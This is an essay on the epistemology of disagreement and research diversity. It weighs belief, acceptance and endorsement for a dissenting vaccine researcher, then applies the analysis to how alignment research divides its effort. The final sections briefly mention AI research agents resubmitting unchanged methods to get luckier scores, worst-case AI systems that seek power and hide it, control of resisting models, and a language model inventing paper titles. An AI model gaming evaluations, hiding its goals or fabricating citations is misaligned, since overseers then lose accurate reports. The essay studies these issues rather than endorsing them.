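The version about work is the strongest. The community's benefit can give Ruth a good reason to continue her trials, just as it could give her a reason to share her data or train students. None of the objections in this section applies to it, because people can choose their work for its consequences and funders can pay them for it. But it doesn't resolve Everett's practical worry. Ruth would have to spend years testing and defending a method that she thinks has about a one in three chance of being better, and do it well enough to persuade others who give it the same odds.

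## Believing a theory, accepting it and working on it

Ruth could conciliate in belief and hold firm in work by lowering her credence to 0.34 and going back to her trials. Justin and colleagues' simulations, which separated rules for belief from rules for testing, suggest that a community can do well this way. But Ruth also plans years of research around the whole-parasite method, argues for it at conferences and asks other people to join her. Most people who do such things believe what they are defending, and philosophers disagree about what could replace that belief.

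### Working on what you doubt

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but can pursue the one making the fastest progress. Suppose the protein method has protected about 40 percent of animals for the past ten years, while the whole-parasite method has gone from 5 percent to 30 in the past two. Ruth could accept that the protein method is better and still have good reason to work on the other.

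Kitcher considered this solution in 1990 and thought it worked only for members of a community. He argued that if Ruth believes the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs, she should also work on that theory, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory makes sense only when we take her colleagues into account.

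Ruth has nine colleagues, so the objection doesn't apply to her. It also seems too strong for a researcher who works alone. Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines works, and a lone researcher thinks there is a 34 percent chance that it's the whole-parasite vaccine. A trial of that vaccine takes one year, and a trial of the protein vaccine takes four. If she starts with the protein vaccine and tries the other only if it fails, she will need 0.66 × 4 + 0.34 × 5, or about 4.3 years on average, to demonstrate a working vaccine. If she starts with the whole-parasite vaccine, she will need 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 5, or about 3.6. So even if she cares only about finding the truth, she should begin with the vaccine she expects to fail. If it does fail, she still learns something true, which is that the vaccine doesn't work.

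### Substitutes for belief

Pursuing a theory is an activity, and Ruth could do it in almost any state of mind. Several philosophers have tried to describe a state of mind that would suit it.

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. To believe something is to feel that it is so, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, gives the example of someone badly frightened by a frog as a child. She can't help feeling that frogs are dangerous, but she accepts that they aren't, and lets her toddler wade in a frog pond. Elgin restricts acceptance to cognitive purposes, so adopting a premise because it is comforting doesn't count. Elgin thinks philosophers should stop asking whether Ruth ought to keep her belief, because we can't control our beliefs any more than our height, though we can decide what to accept.

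Bas van Fraassen uses "accept" differently in *The Scientific Image* (1980). For him, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is right about everything observable and commits herself to working within its framework. A physicist can therefore accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. This sense of the word doesn't help Ruth, because people can observe whether a vaccine protects them. To accept her method in this sense, she would have to believe the thing she doubts.

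Sanford Goldberg proposes an attitude he calls speculation. A person speculates that a claim is true if she thinks it more likely than not but thinks the evidence too weak for belief. Ruth's credence of 0.34 is too low to qualify. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, points out that requiring a claim to be more likely than not is too strict when there are more than two options. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in one theory and 0.3 in each of two others clearly favors the first, but by Goldberg's definition she does not speculate that it is true. Barnett suggests requiring only that the theory be the most likely option, but Ruth's method fails that test too.

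Barnett's own proposal is inclination, which is how the evidence looks to a person when she sets aside what other people think. Jurors do something similar when a judge tells them to ignore a video that the police obtained illegally. Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* uses the example of a math problem. You get 3, but the answer in the back of the book is 4. You check your work twice and still get 3. You now believe that the answer is 4, but 3 still seems right. Similarly, Ruth can bet on the protein method while her own reading of the data still puts the whole-parasite method at 0.7.

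Finally, Will Fleisher argues for endorsement, an attitude in which a researcher is resiliently committed to a theory and advocates it during inquiry. The table compares all these attitudes with belief.

| Attitude | Is it voluntary? | What evidence does it need? | Does it license assertion? | Can Ruth have it at 0.34? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | At least enough to make the claim more likely than not | Yes | No |
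| Pursuit (Laudan) | Yes | Signs of progress | Only the assertion that the theory is worth working on | Yes |
| Acceptance (Cohen) | Yes | No fixed minimum | For the purpose at hand, as when a lawyer argues a case | Yes |
| Acceptance (van Fraassen) | Only the commitment is | Enough for belief in everything the theory says about observable things | Yes, within the theory's framework | No |
| Acceptance (Elgin) | Yes | Evidence that leaves competent people divided | As a premise in serious reasoning | Yes |
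| Speculation (Goldberg) | No | Enough to make the claim more likely than not | Yes, in philosophy | No |
| Inclination (Barnett) | No | Support from everything except other people's opinions | Yes, in philosophy | Yes |
| Endorsement (Fleisher) | Usually | Only enough to keep the theory a live possibility | Yes, as advocacy within the field | Yes |

Inclination and endorsement are the most promising options for Ruth, because the accounts of both explain how she could defend her method in public without thinking it is probably the better one.

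### Endorsing a theory for the good of inquiry

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an entomologist named Ellie who studies a brightly colored moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie also thinks this is the likelier explanation, but hardly anyone is working on the rival idea that the moths use their colors to signal to one another, so she takes it up. She defends it in print, sometimes says outright that it is true, and sticks with it when her colleagues object. Outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

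If Ruth endorses the whole-parasite method, then at work she is willing to say it is the better method, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it and doesn't drop it after one bad result. She must also regard it as a live possibility and aim to help inquiry succeed. Fleisher first presented these seven conditions as requirements. *A Defense of Endorsement* treats them as typical features instead, and now allows that someone may both believe and endorse the same claim. An endorsement applies only within a field of research, so when Ruth places a bet or advises a health ministry, she should go by her credence.

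A researcher can have reasons to endorse a theory that are not evidence that it is true. Fleisher calls them inquisitive reasons, meaning reasons to think that pursuing the theory will help inquiry succeed. Some concern the theory's promise. It may be easy to test, or it may come with an analogy that suggests new experiments, as when chemists pictured atoms as billiard balls. Others are social, such as a shortage of people working on the theory or a danger of premature consensus. A researcher's own equipment, contacts and enthusiasm count too. If no other researchers will work on the whole-parasite method, Ruth has a reason to endorse it, even though their reluctance is, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

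The list of such reasons could easily grow too long. Suppose endorsing a theory would let Ruth work near a good sandwich shop, and she thinks better when she has eaten well. Fleisher says this is the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't meet the standards of her field. He compares it to a chess player moving a rook to reveal an intimidating tattoo on his arm. Showing the tattoo may help him win, but that isn't a chess reason for the move.

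Fleisher is less strict about money. He agrees that Berker's atheist would be irrational to believe in God to get a grant, but he thinks she might rationally *endorse* theism because of the discoveries that would follow. This seems wrong by his own standard, since a grant for professing a view is more like the sandwich than a neglected line of research. She also wouldn't get the money, because the foundation funds only believers. Ruth's case is much better. She doesn't claim that her method is likely to win, so the trade-off objection doesn't apply, and the benefit she hopes for comes from testing the method she endorses.

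### Weighing the reasons

Fleisher also offers a mathematical version. A researcher should endorse whichever theory has the highest expected value:

EV(endorsing a) = Σ P(S | endorsing a) × u(endorsing a in S),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and u is the value to her of endorsing the theory in that state. What makes this different from ordinary decision theory is a set of five constraints on u:

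1. Endorsing a theory is worth at least as much if the theory is true as if it is false.
2. Endorsing a more informative theory is worth at least as much as endorsing a less informative one.
3. Nothing is worth less than endorsing a contradiction.
4. The value rises in proportion to the researcher's marginal contribution, which is how much she adds to the project's chance of success.
5. The value of endorsing a theory becomes much higher once she has endorsed it. Fleisher calls this inertia.

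The fourth constraint comes from Strevens, who showed that rewarding scientists for their marginal contributions would divide them well among projects. The scientists in Fleisher's account don't need the reward, because they care about the contribution itself.

The constraints leave open how much truth should count. Suppose Ruth's marginal contribution, in percentage points, counts double if the method she endorses is really the better one. If m is her contribution and c is her credence that the method is better, the expected value is

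2m × c + m × (1 − c) = m × (1 + c).

The contributions below come from Kitcher's formula with the same numbers as before (p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.3 and k = 0.2). Ruth's credence is 0.66 in the protein method and 0.34 in the whole-parasite method.

| Where her nine colleagues work | Value of endorsing the protein method | Value of endorsing the whole-parasite method |
|---|---|---|
| All nine on the protein method | 1.50 × 1.66 = 2.5 | 5.44 × 1.34 = 7.3 |
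| Five on the protein method, four on the whole parasite | 3.33 × 1.66 = 5.5 | 2.44 × 1.34 = 3.3 |

When nobody else is working on the whole-parasite method, endorsing it is the better choice for Ruth by a wide margin. If four colleagues were already working on it, she should endorse the protein method instead.

Inertia matters if the four colleagues arrive after Ruth does. Without it, she would go back to the protein method as soon as they joined her. If having endorsed the whole-parasite method doubles its value to her, she stays, because that method is then worth 6.5 to her and the protein method 5.5. She leaves only if her credence falls below about 0.22. If having endorsed the method triples its value, she stays at any credence above zero.

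This is a serious gap in the framework. Fleisher requires that the value become "much higher" but sets no limit, and a tripling is enough to keep Ruth on a nearly hopeless method for good. A community of people like her could stay divided permanently, like Zollman's stubborn researchers. Some inertia is sensible, because a researcher loses equipment and expertise when she switches. But those losses already reduce what she could contribute elsewhere, so the fourth constraint accounts for them. Any further inertia needs a separate justification, and probably a stopping rule, such as a date by which the trials must show some success.

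### How inclinations can make a group more accurate

Barnett's case for inclination starts with a voting example. Five people on a logic team each work on a problem with two possible answers, and the team submits the majority's answer. Vi is right 90 percent of the time and the others 75 percent, and their errors are independent. If everyone copies Vi, the team is right 90 percent of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer, it is right about 93 percent of the time.

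Suppose Ash, one of Vi's teammates, sees that Vi disagrees with her. Ash should now think Vi is probably right. But Ash's vote affects the result only if the other four split two against two, in which case two of them reached the same answer as Ash. *Six Roles for Inclination* concludes that she should vote for her own answer, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

With Barnett's numbers, however, Ash's choice makes no difference if her other teammates vote for their own answers. When Ash and two others disagree with Vi and a fourth teammate, the odds are even, with 9 × 3 for Vi's side and 3 × 3 × 3 for Ash's. The result depends heavily on how good Vi is.

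| Vi's accuracy | Everyone votes for their own answer | One teammate copies Vi | Two or more copy Vi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

So the argument is strongest when nobody on the team is much better than the rest, as is the case among peers. It also requires that people make different mistakes, as *Six Roles for Inclination* acknowledges. Ruth and her colleagues have all read the same papers, so their mistakes probably overlap and they would gain less than the logic team. Even so, if the ten had to vote on which vaccine to recommend, Ruth should usually vote for the one that looks better to her, because her vote would add no information if she copied the other nine.

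Barnett extends the idea from votes to research. Holly is one of fifty doctors who treat and study an illness. Forty-five of them are inclined to think drug X works better, while Holly and four others are inclined toward drug Y. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, but she may do well to study Y, because the group benefits when both drugs are studied and doctors do their best research on the drug that seems better to them.

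This is close to what Ruth needs, but inclinations are a poor guide to how many people should work on each method. If all ten vaccine researchers followed their inclinations, nine would work on the protein method and one on the whole parasite, whereas the best split in Kitcher's example was six and four. Researchers who endorse methods as Fleisher recommends consider how many others are working on each one, so some of Ruth's colleagues would join her even though they have never seen the data as she does. Fleisher therefore treats inclination as one inquisitive reason among several. It counts as a reason because a researcher who finds a theory convincing will probably work harder on it and notice evidence for it that others miss.

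Barnett thinks philosophers should still act on some reasons for self-doubt. A philosopher who learns that she overrates elegant theories, for example, should correct for that bias. Doing so makes her more accurate and still leaves plenty of disagreement in the field. But if every philosopher corrected for the fact that others disagree, Barnett thinks, they would all suspend judgment.

### Should disagreement weaken acceptance too?

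Someone might reply that the same problem arises when the debate is about acceptance instead of belief. In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay points out that acceptance comes in degrees, because people can be more or less willing to use a claim as a premise. A conciliationist can then say that Ruth should become less willing to rely on her method when she has no reason to think herself better placed than her opponents.

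Elgin answers that if researchers suspended acceptance of every premise that some peer rejected, they would have very little left to reason with. Paleontologists, for example, disagree about whether Neanderthals died out or have descendants alive today, and also about the Neanderthals' tools, communities and resistance to disease. Elgin would rather test both positions by letting each side use its own premises and develop its position as far as it can.

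The drawback is real, but Elgin may overstate it. A paleontologist who merely supposes that the Neanderthals died out can work out what pattern to expect in the bones, and can plan an excavation just as well as one who accepts that they did. Elgin also limits her tolerance to cases where the evidence is equivocal and both opinions are worth accepting. A split of nine to one is some sign that the evidence isn't evenly balanced, though at 0.34 the question is still open.

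Kraay defends Elgin against seven objections. He thinks the strongest is that people can't predict whether their own persistence will help their community. Ruth would have to foresee how her colleagues will react, what they will then discover and how that will affect everyone else. Kraay thinks this asks too much of her, and that appealing to precedent would be little better, because people would disagree about which past cases resemble hers. He suggests that Elgin's view would work better as a defense of general rules than of individual decisions. A community could ask which rule about persistence would serve it best if nearly everyone followed it, and Ruth would be entitled to persist if that rule allowed it. This seems right, but a rule that simply allowed persistence would be too crude, since the best rule in the simulations varied with the kind of community.

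### Is it honest to argue for what you don't believe?

When Ruth tells a conference that the whole-parasite method is the better one, listeners may assume that she believes it. If she doesn't, she seems to be misleading them.

Fleisher replies that researchers make two kinds of assertion. If Ruth reports that her vaccine protected 62 of 100 animals, she expects people to believe it because she said it, so she should believe it herself. If she says that her method is better, she is answering the question the whole field is arguing about, and she expects people to disagree and ask for her reasons. As long as everyone understands this, she deceives nobody. Fleisher adds that sincerity is not only a matter of belief. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly hoping you will stay is insincere, whatever she believes you will do. In his view, sincerity means intending to cooperate without deceiving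 people or misrepresenting oneself.

The reply works best in philosophy, where few people would accept a theory of free will on a speaker's word. It is weaker in vaccine research because a health official or journalist in the audience may well take Ruth's statement as an expert's verdict. Fleisher accepts that such confusion will happen but thinks the benefits of debate outweigh it. He recommends explaining to outsiders how researchers use such statements. A simpler remedy is for Ruth to state her credence along with her argument.

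Some critics also worry about incentives. In *Against Publishing Without Belief*, Basu (2024) compares academics to journalists, who are also under pressure to publish, and connects that pressure with the spread of misinformation. The worry is that if researchers may publish what they don't believe, a few will publish whatever gets attention. Fleisher suspects that requiring belief would make things worse, because ambitious researchers would have a motive to convince themselves of their own conclusions. Neither side offers data on this. The most important rule is that researchers report their results truthfully, and it still applies when they endorse a theory without believing it.

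### Is endorsement strong enough?

Elizabeth Jackson thinks endorsement is spineless. Suppose a philosopher defends a theory in a lecture and later admits to being only 40 percent confident in it. Jackson doubts that this person has the kind of commitment philosophers should have to their deepest convictions.

Fleisher answers that endorsement can survive more contrary evidence than belief can. When strong evidence pushes a believer's credence below 0.5, she has to give up the belief or become irrational. An endorser can carry on because she still has her inquisitive reasons. Fleisher cites Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers as an example, and holds that researchers like them can recognize that a theory is improbable and still have good reason to risk their careers on it.

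This shows that it can be reasonable for an endorser to persist, but not that she will. Everett worried that people need real conviction to endure years of rejection, and a good reason to continue may not give them that conviction. Marshall is also an awkward example because he probably believed his theory, given that he drank bacteria to support it.

Inclination may help here. Barnett imagines a logician who solves a problem and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong half the time. She loses confidence in her answer but can still defend it sincerely, because her reasoning still seems right to her. If asked to defend the opposite answer, she would have little to say and might feel that she was tricking her audience. Similarly, Ruth doubts her method because nine colleagues reject it, but the arguments that first persuaded her still appeal to her. A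 colleague who joined her only because the protein method was crowded would have to work without that inclination.

### Does dissent need a believer?

Psychologists have tested something close to this by comparing real dissenters with devil's advocates. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two others also favored a low award. In some groups another member, B, agreed as well. In others, B argued for a high award, either because B apparently believed in it or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were identical in both cases. Afterward, each participant listed her thoughts about the case.

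*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001) reported that people who faced a real dissenter had a larger share of original thoughts, gave more consideration to the opposite position and changed their own attitudes more. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for what they already believed. Hearing a devil's advocate may have made them feel they had already given the other side enough consideration.

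Participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One really held the assigned position, one held the opposite position, and one had an unknown opinion. This time the researchers counted participants' solutions and rated their quality. The authentic dissenter did better than all three.

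The most revealing of the three is the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position and whose group knew it. This dissent was still less effective than the authentic kind, so a lack of belief can't be the whole reason devil's advocates do badly. Playing a role seems to weaken dissent by itself. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

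Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied how groups look for information, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members favored the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Kraay reports that real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to prevent confirmation bias in the search for information, and uses such results to answer the suggestion that researchers could simply entertain rival ideas without accepting them.

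These experiments are more than twenty years old, and they measured what people thought or read in a single session. Later replications with larger samples would make them more convincing. Even if they replicate, they don't show that dissenters need a high credence, because none of them included a dissenter who was committed to a position and openly thought it was probably false. Ruth chose her method, knows it thoroughly and has committed years of work to it, whereas a devil's advocate takes on a position for an hour because someone asked.

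They do suggest a risk in complete candor. If Ruth announces that her credence in her method is 0.34, her colleagues may treat her as a devil's advocate and stop taking her arguments seriously. Keeping quiet would avoid that but make the charge of insincerity much harder to answer. Her best option is probably to give both numbers, 0.7 from her own reading of the data and 0.34 overall. That is honest, and it shows her colleagues that her disagreement is real.

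The risk also affects only her influence on other people's thinking. If Ruth's vaccine protects 62 of 100 animals, that result is as useful to the community as if she had been certain of success. Her colleagues can learn from it even if they don't find her a stimulating opponent. A community that needs four people on the whole-parasite method could therefore leave most of the arguing to Ruth and recruit the other three for their skill at running trials.

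## How alignment research divides its effort

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. They disagree about how hard the problem is and which methods will still work on systems much more capable than today's. Whether they would learn faster by spreading their effort across more approaches depends on how they divide it now and how closely the field resembles the research communities in the models.

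### Who works on what

The most detailed recent count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It sorts the field into about 70 agendas, or research programs with similar methods or aims. The accompanying website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, has staff estimates for most of them. Here are the sums by category:

| Category | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed |
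|---|---|---|
| Training, monitoring and controlling models from the outside | More than 800 | 222 |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models | 380 to 930 | 202 |
| Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behavior | More than 360 | 183 |
| Groups of AI systems, and whose values AI should follow | 40 to 65 | 62 |
| Using AI to explain or supervise other AI | 20 to 80 | 25 |
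| Theory | 14 to 73 | 65 |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 12 to 115 | 13 |

More than 500 of the people in the first row do iterative alignment, which means training a model, looking at its behavior and adjusting the training. Between 100 and 200 researchers do reverse engineering, the attempt to work out exactly what a model computes. Three researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an effort to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

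These are rough guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and says its reviewers specialize in almost none of the work. Some ranges are very wide, such as the 5 to 50 people estimated for control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be resisting their overseers. Debate and agent foundations have no estimate, and the totals count some people twice because a researcher can belong to several agendas. Arb Research also says that the 500 people in iterative alignment work on it only "in some sense", presumably because the same work makes a commercial product more useful.

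The first version of the review also contained errors that a language model had apparently introduced. A commenter from AE Studio, a company in the review, pointed out that the titles of all three of its listed papers were invented. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website now gives the correct titles in its entry for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20 percent a year, so the totals for late 2026 are probably higher. But theory would still be far behind iterative alignment even if the totals contained large errors.

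Much less is known about funding. Arb Research does not collate funding figures, and its website mostly names funders without amounts. "Most of the industry" pays for iterative alignment, while only two of the nine theory agendas have a named funder, though the reviewers may have missed some. Companies also decide how many of their own staff do this work, and safety teams made up less than 5 percent of employees at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared.

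### The case for more spread

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "portfolio approach" in 2017. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so she wanted teams to work from different assumptions in the hope that some would be right. The proposal predates today's language models, but others have since made similar arguments.

AE Studio is a software consultancy that spent its early profits on brain–computer interfaces and turned to alignment in 2023. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the space of possible approaches and might be stuck on ones that merely looked best locally. Its ten suggestions for neglected work included studying how the brain produces empathy and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. It supported the strategy with a simple calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have a 1 percent chance of being crucial, and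 the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With 1,000 such approaches, it is above 99 percent.

This shows that many approaches that are each unlikely to work can together be a good bet, but it leaves out the number of researchers. AE Studio had about 15 people on alignment in 2025. If they divided their time equally among 100 approaches, each approach would get about eight weeks of one person's time a year. A 1 percent chance of success is then much too high an estimate for any approach that needs a team, as it would be for Kitcher's methods that need a critical mass of researchers.

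Some funders also look for unusual research. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, has offered grants specifically for underexplored approaches. ARIA, a British government research agency, helps fund several of the smaller agendas on the review's website, including the learning-theoretic one.

But a funder can only choose among agendas that somebody has thought of. Adam Shimi, a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, wanted to produce new ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out the reasoning. None of the existing approaches seemed to offer a full solution, and important discoveries have often come from combining partial evidence found from different angles. Yet newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and absorbed their way of seeing the problem, while those who tried to start alone got hardly any feedback.

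Shimi's answer was Refine, an incubator that ran from August to October 2022 with five participants. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism, and writing. Their mentor was a generalist who would not steer them toward an agenda of his own.

Refine failed to meet its own main target. Shimi reports in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants came out with a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one needed more training. All five said they would highly recommend the program, and together they had published about 25 posts.

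Shimi blames the program's design more than the idea behind it. He had advertised on websites popular with people already interested in alignment, so he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thinks he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas, and given them a thorough model of the problem sooner. The program had five people and lasted three months, so its result is weak evidence about whether a longer one could work. It does suggest that variety is harder to create than in the models, where Kitcher's researchers choose from a fixed list of methods and Wu's can reach a new approach by changing one item at random.

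Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. He wrote that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he preferred to work on that question himself. Interest in new framings has continued, however. *affine a retrospective* describes the first AFFINE alignment seminar, an intensive retreat based on peer tutoring that had "frame-finding" as one of its main aims.

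### The case for concentration

Agreement can be a sign that researchers are making progress. At the end of its review, Arb Research quotes Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. He says his colleagues' interests had drifted apart for a decade, but then one spring their conversations became more concrete and useful, as if their separate paths had led them all to "a shared space". If researchers reach the same view independently, their findings reinforce one another, and it would be strange to move some of them to other work just for variety.

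How much the agreement is worth depends on how independently people reached it. Demski was describing his usual circle, whose members had been talking to each other for years. If Shimi is right that newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions, much of the agreement in the wider field comes from a few shared assumptions.

Another argument is that some agendas are worse than others, or no longer needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the article itself says that some of the biggest problems are far from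 solved.

The argument from feedback doesn't require such optimism. Researchers who work with existing models can quickly find out whether an idea has any effect. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes an agenda that uses this advantage. Its researchers have given up on a complete account of how a model works, and use simple tools to work on specific problems such as detecting hidden goals. They test the tools on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems they expect later. A theorist may wait years for comparable evidence, and until then has little to rely on except other people's opinions.

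### Are the prospects close enough?

Dividing effort pays when rival approaches have similar prospects, but Kitcher's condition also depends on how quickly each responds to more people. Suppose 500 researchers work on the leading agenda and nobody works on its rival. With k as the rate at which extra people raise an agenda's chance of success, the next researcher does more good on the rival if

(rival's full prospects) / (leader's full prospects) > e^(−500k).

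If k is 0.01, the 500 have realized 99 percent of their agenda's potential, and the next person should join the rival even if its prospects are only 1 percent as good. If k is 0.001, they have realized 39 percent, and the next person should join the rival only if its prospects are at least 61 percent as good.

So people who think alignment needs an enormous effort have less reason to spread out, at least while the field is small. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* considers whether the problem is about the size of the Apollo program, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. A few hundred people would hardly exhaust the useful work in the leading approach to a problem that large. The essay also treats the difficulty of alignment as a major reason experts' views vary so widely. Nobody knows k or the agendas' prospects well enough to calculate the right split, but the formula shows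 that an agenda can be a long shot and still deserve a few more people.

### Is the feedback noisy?

For problems with a good test, feedback can be fast and fairly clear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and got a score. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The scores were still somewhat noisy, and a few agents resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier result.

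The bigger difficulty is that a precise score may measure the wrong thing. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for only one test, the improvement didn't generalize. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic's Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training a model on cases much like those in a test raised its score on that test but did not help in separate audits. Teaching the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and nearly eliminated its misbehavior on the test.

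An idea can also fail to transfer for more ordinary reasons. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. One of the best methods worked well on small models. When the researchers tried it on a production model, it improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted it properly.

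In the bandit models, bad luck eventually averages out if researchers keep testing, but repeating a misleading test doesn't correct its error. Alignment is therefore closer to Louis and Dubova's simulations, where apparent success was a poor guide to actual success. The risk of misleading tests is a reason to want a variety of tests as well as methods. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues more broadly that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

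### Can researchers learn about an agenda without pursuing it?

In a bandit model, a method that nobody tries yields no information, and this is partly true of alignment research. Sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, was one of the most popular agendas of 2025, with 44 listed papers and posts and 50 to 100 researchers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked on it, published disappointing results on practical tasks and made it a lower priority. Researchers would have struggled to learn this without building the tools and trying them.

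But one team's bad results did not end interpretability research, because many other teams were working on it. Theory agendas have far fewer researchers. If the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda lost confidence and moved to other work, that research would stop. Premature convergence is therefore a more realistic danger for the small agendas than for interpretability as a whole.

Outsiders can sometimes judge a theory agenda without joining it, by checking a proof or finding a gap in an argument. David Matolcsi, for instance, has published critiques of two such agendas. Arb Research found that technical critiques are somewhat rare, though it warns that its coverage of them is poor. More criticism of this kind would be a low-effort way to learn which small agendas deserve more people, and the bandit models don't include it.

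### Would the agendas fail for the same reason?

AE Studio's figure of 63 percent assumed that the 100 approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on some assumption about future AI that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 2 percent chance of being crucial, and if it is false, none of them works. Each still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to

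0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43.

Adding more approaches of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.5, so one approach that doesn't need the assumption would be worth more than another hundred that do.

The review's website gives a rough guide to these assumptions by labeling most agendas with the difficulty of the problem they are meant for. In the "average case", for example, AI systems have goals that are fairly easy to shape, and they find it hard to deceive people. In the "worst case", they seek power and hide it well. Of the 25 agendas on training and controlling models from the outside, 16 are meant for the average case and only one, control, for the worst. Six of the nine theory agendas are meant for the worst case and none for the average case.

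The best-staffed agenda and the theory agendas would tend to fail in different circumstances, and a weaker approach is most useful to a community when that is true. This is the strongest reason I can find in the figures for moving some people to theory. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's optimism will reply that the worst case is too unlikely to matter. Someone more pessimistic may doubt that a few more theorists would help in that case. These are disagreements about the world, and the benefits of diversity can't settle them.

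A long list of agendas can also lack variety. *Orthodox Problems*, from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that could help with the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist being shut down or changed. The list of problems reflects one school of thought, so other researchers would count differently.

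### When the researchers are AI systems

AI agents now do some alignment research, and they can be very good at it. Two researchers on Wen and colleagues' team spent seven days tuning existing methods for training a strong model under weak supervision. They closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Nine copies of Claude closed 97 percent of the gap in five days. If agents like these come to do most of the field's research, the variety of their ideas will matter more than the variety of people's ideas.

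AI research agents tend to propose similar ideas when left to themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas across 12 scientific fields, using five language models and five ways of organizing the work. Within a research area, the AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers, although the instructions asked for novelty. They also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did. Switching models added little variety, since different models proposed overlapping ideas. Four of the five models were small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, so model weakness alone doesn't explain the lack of variety.

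This bunching is easy to miss. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. In *Beneath the Diff* (2026), an agent's work looked equally varied on the surface throughout a run, but between steps 30 and 300 the spread of its underlying methods fell from the equivalent of about six equally common methods to about three.

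Sharing results can make agents converge, much as it did in Zollman's complete network. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents began with different designs, but a shared leaderboard led them to adopt the same one. Their designs became more varied again when the system set aside part of their effort for variety. Training can also increase variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that a small model proposed a wider range of research after training that rewarded originality and exposed it to less familiar moves early on.

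Wen and colleagues tested whether variety improves results. They gave each of nine agents a different starting direction and compared them with nine agents that chose their own. All of them could read one another's findings. The agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few kinds of method, while the others stayed varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference.

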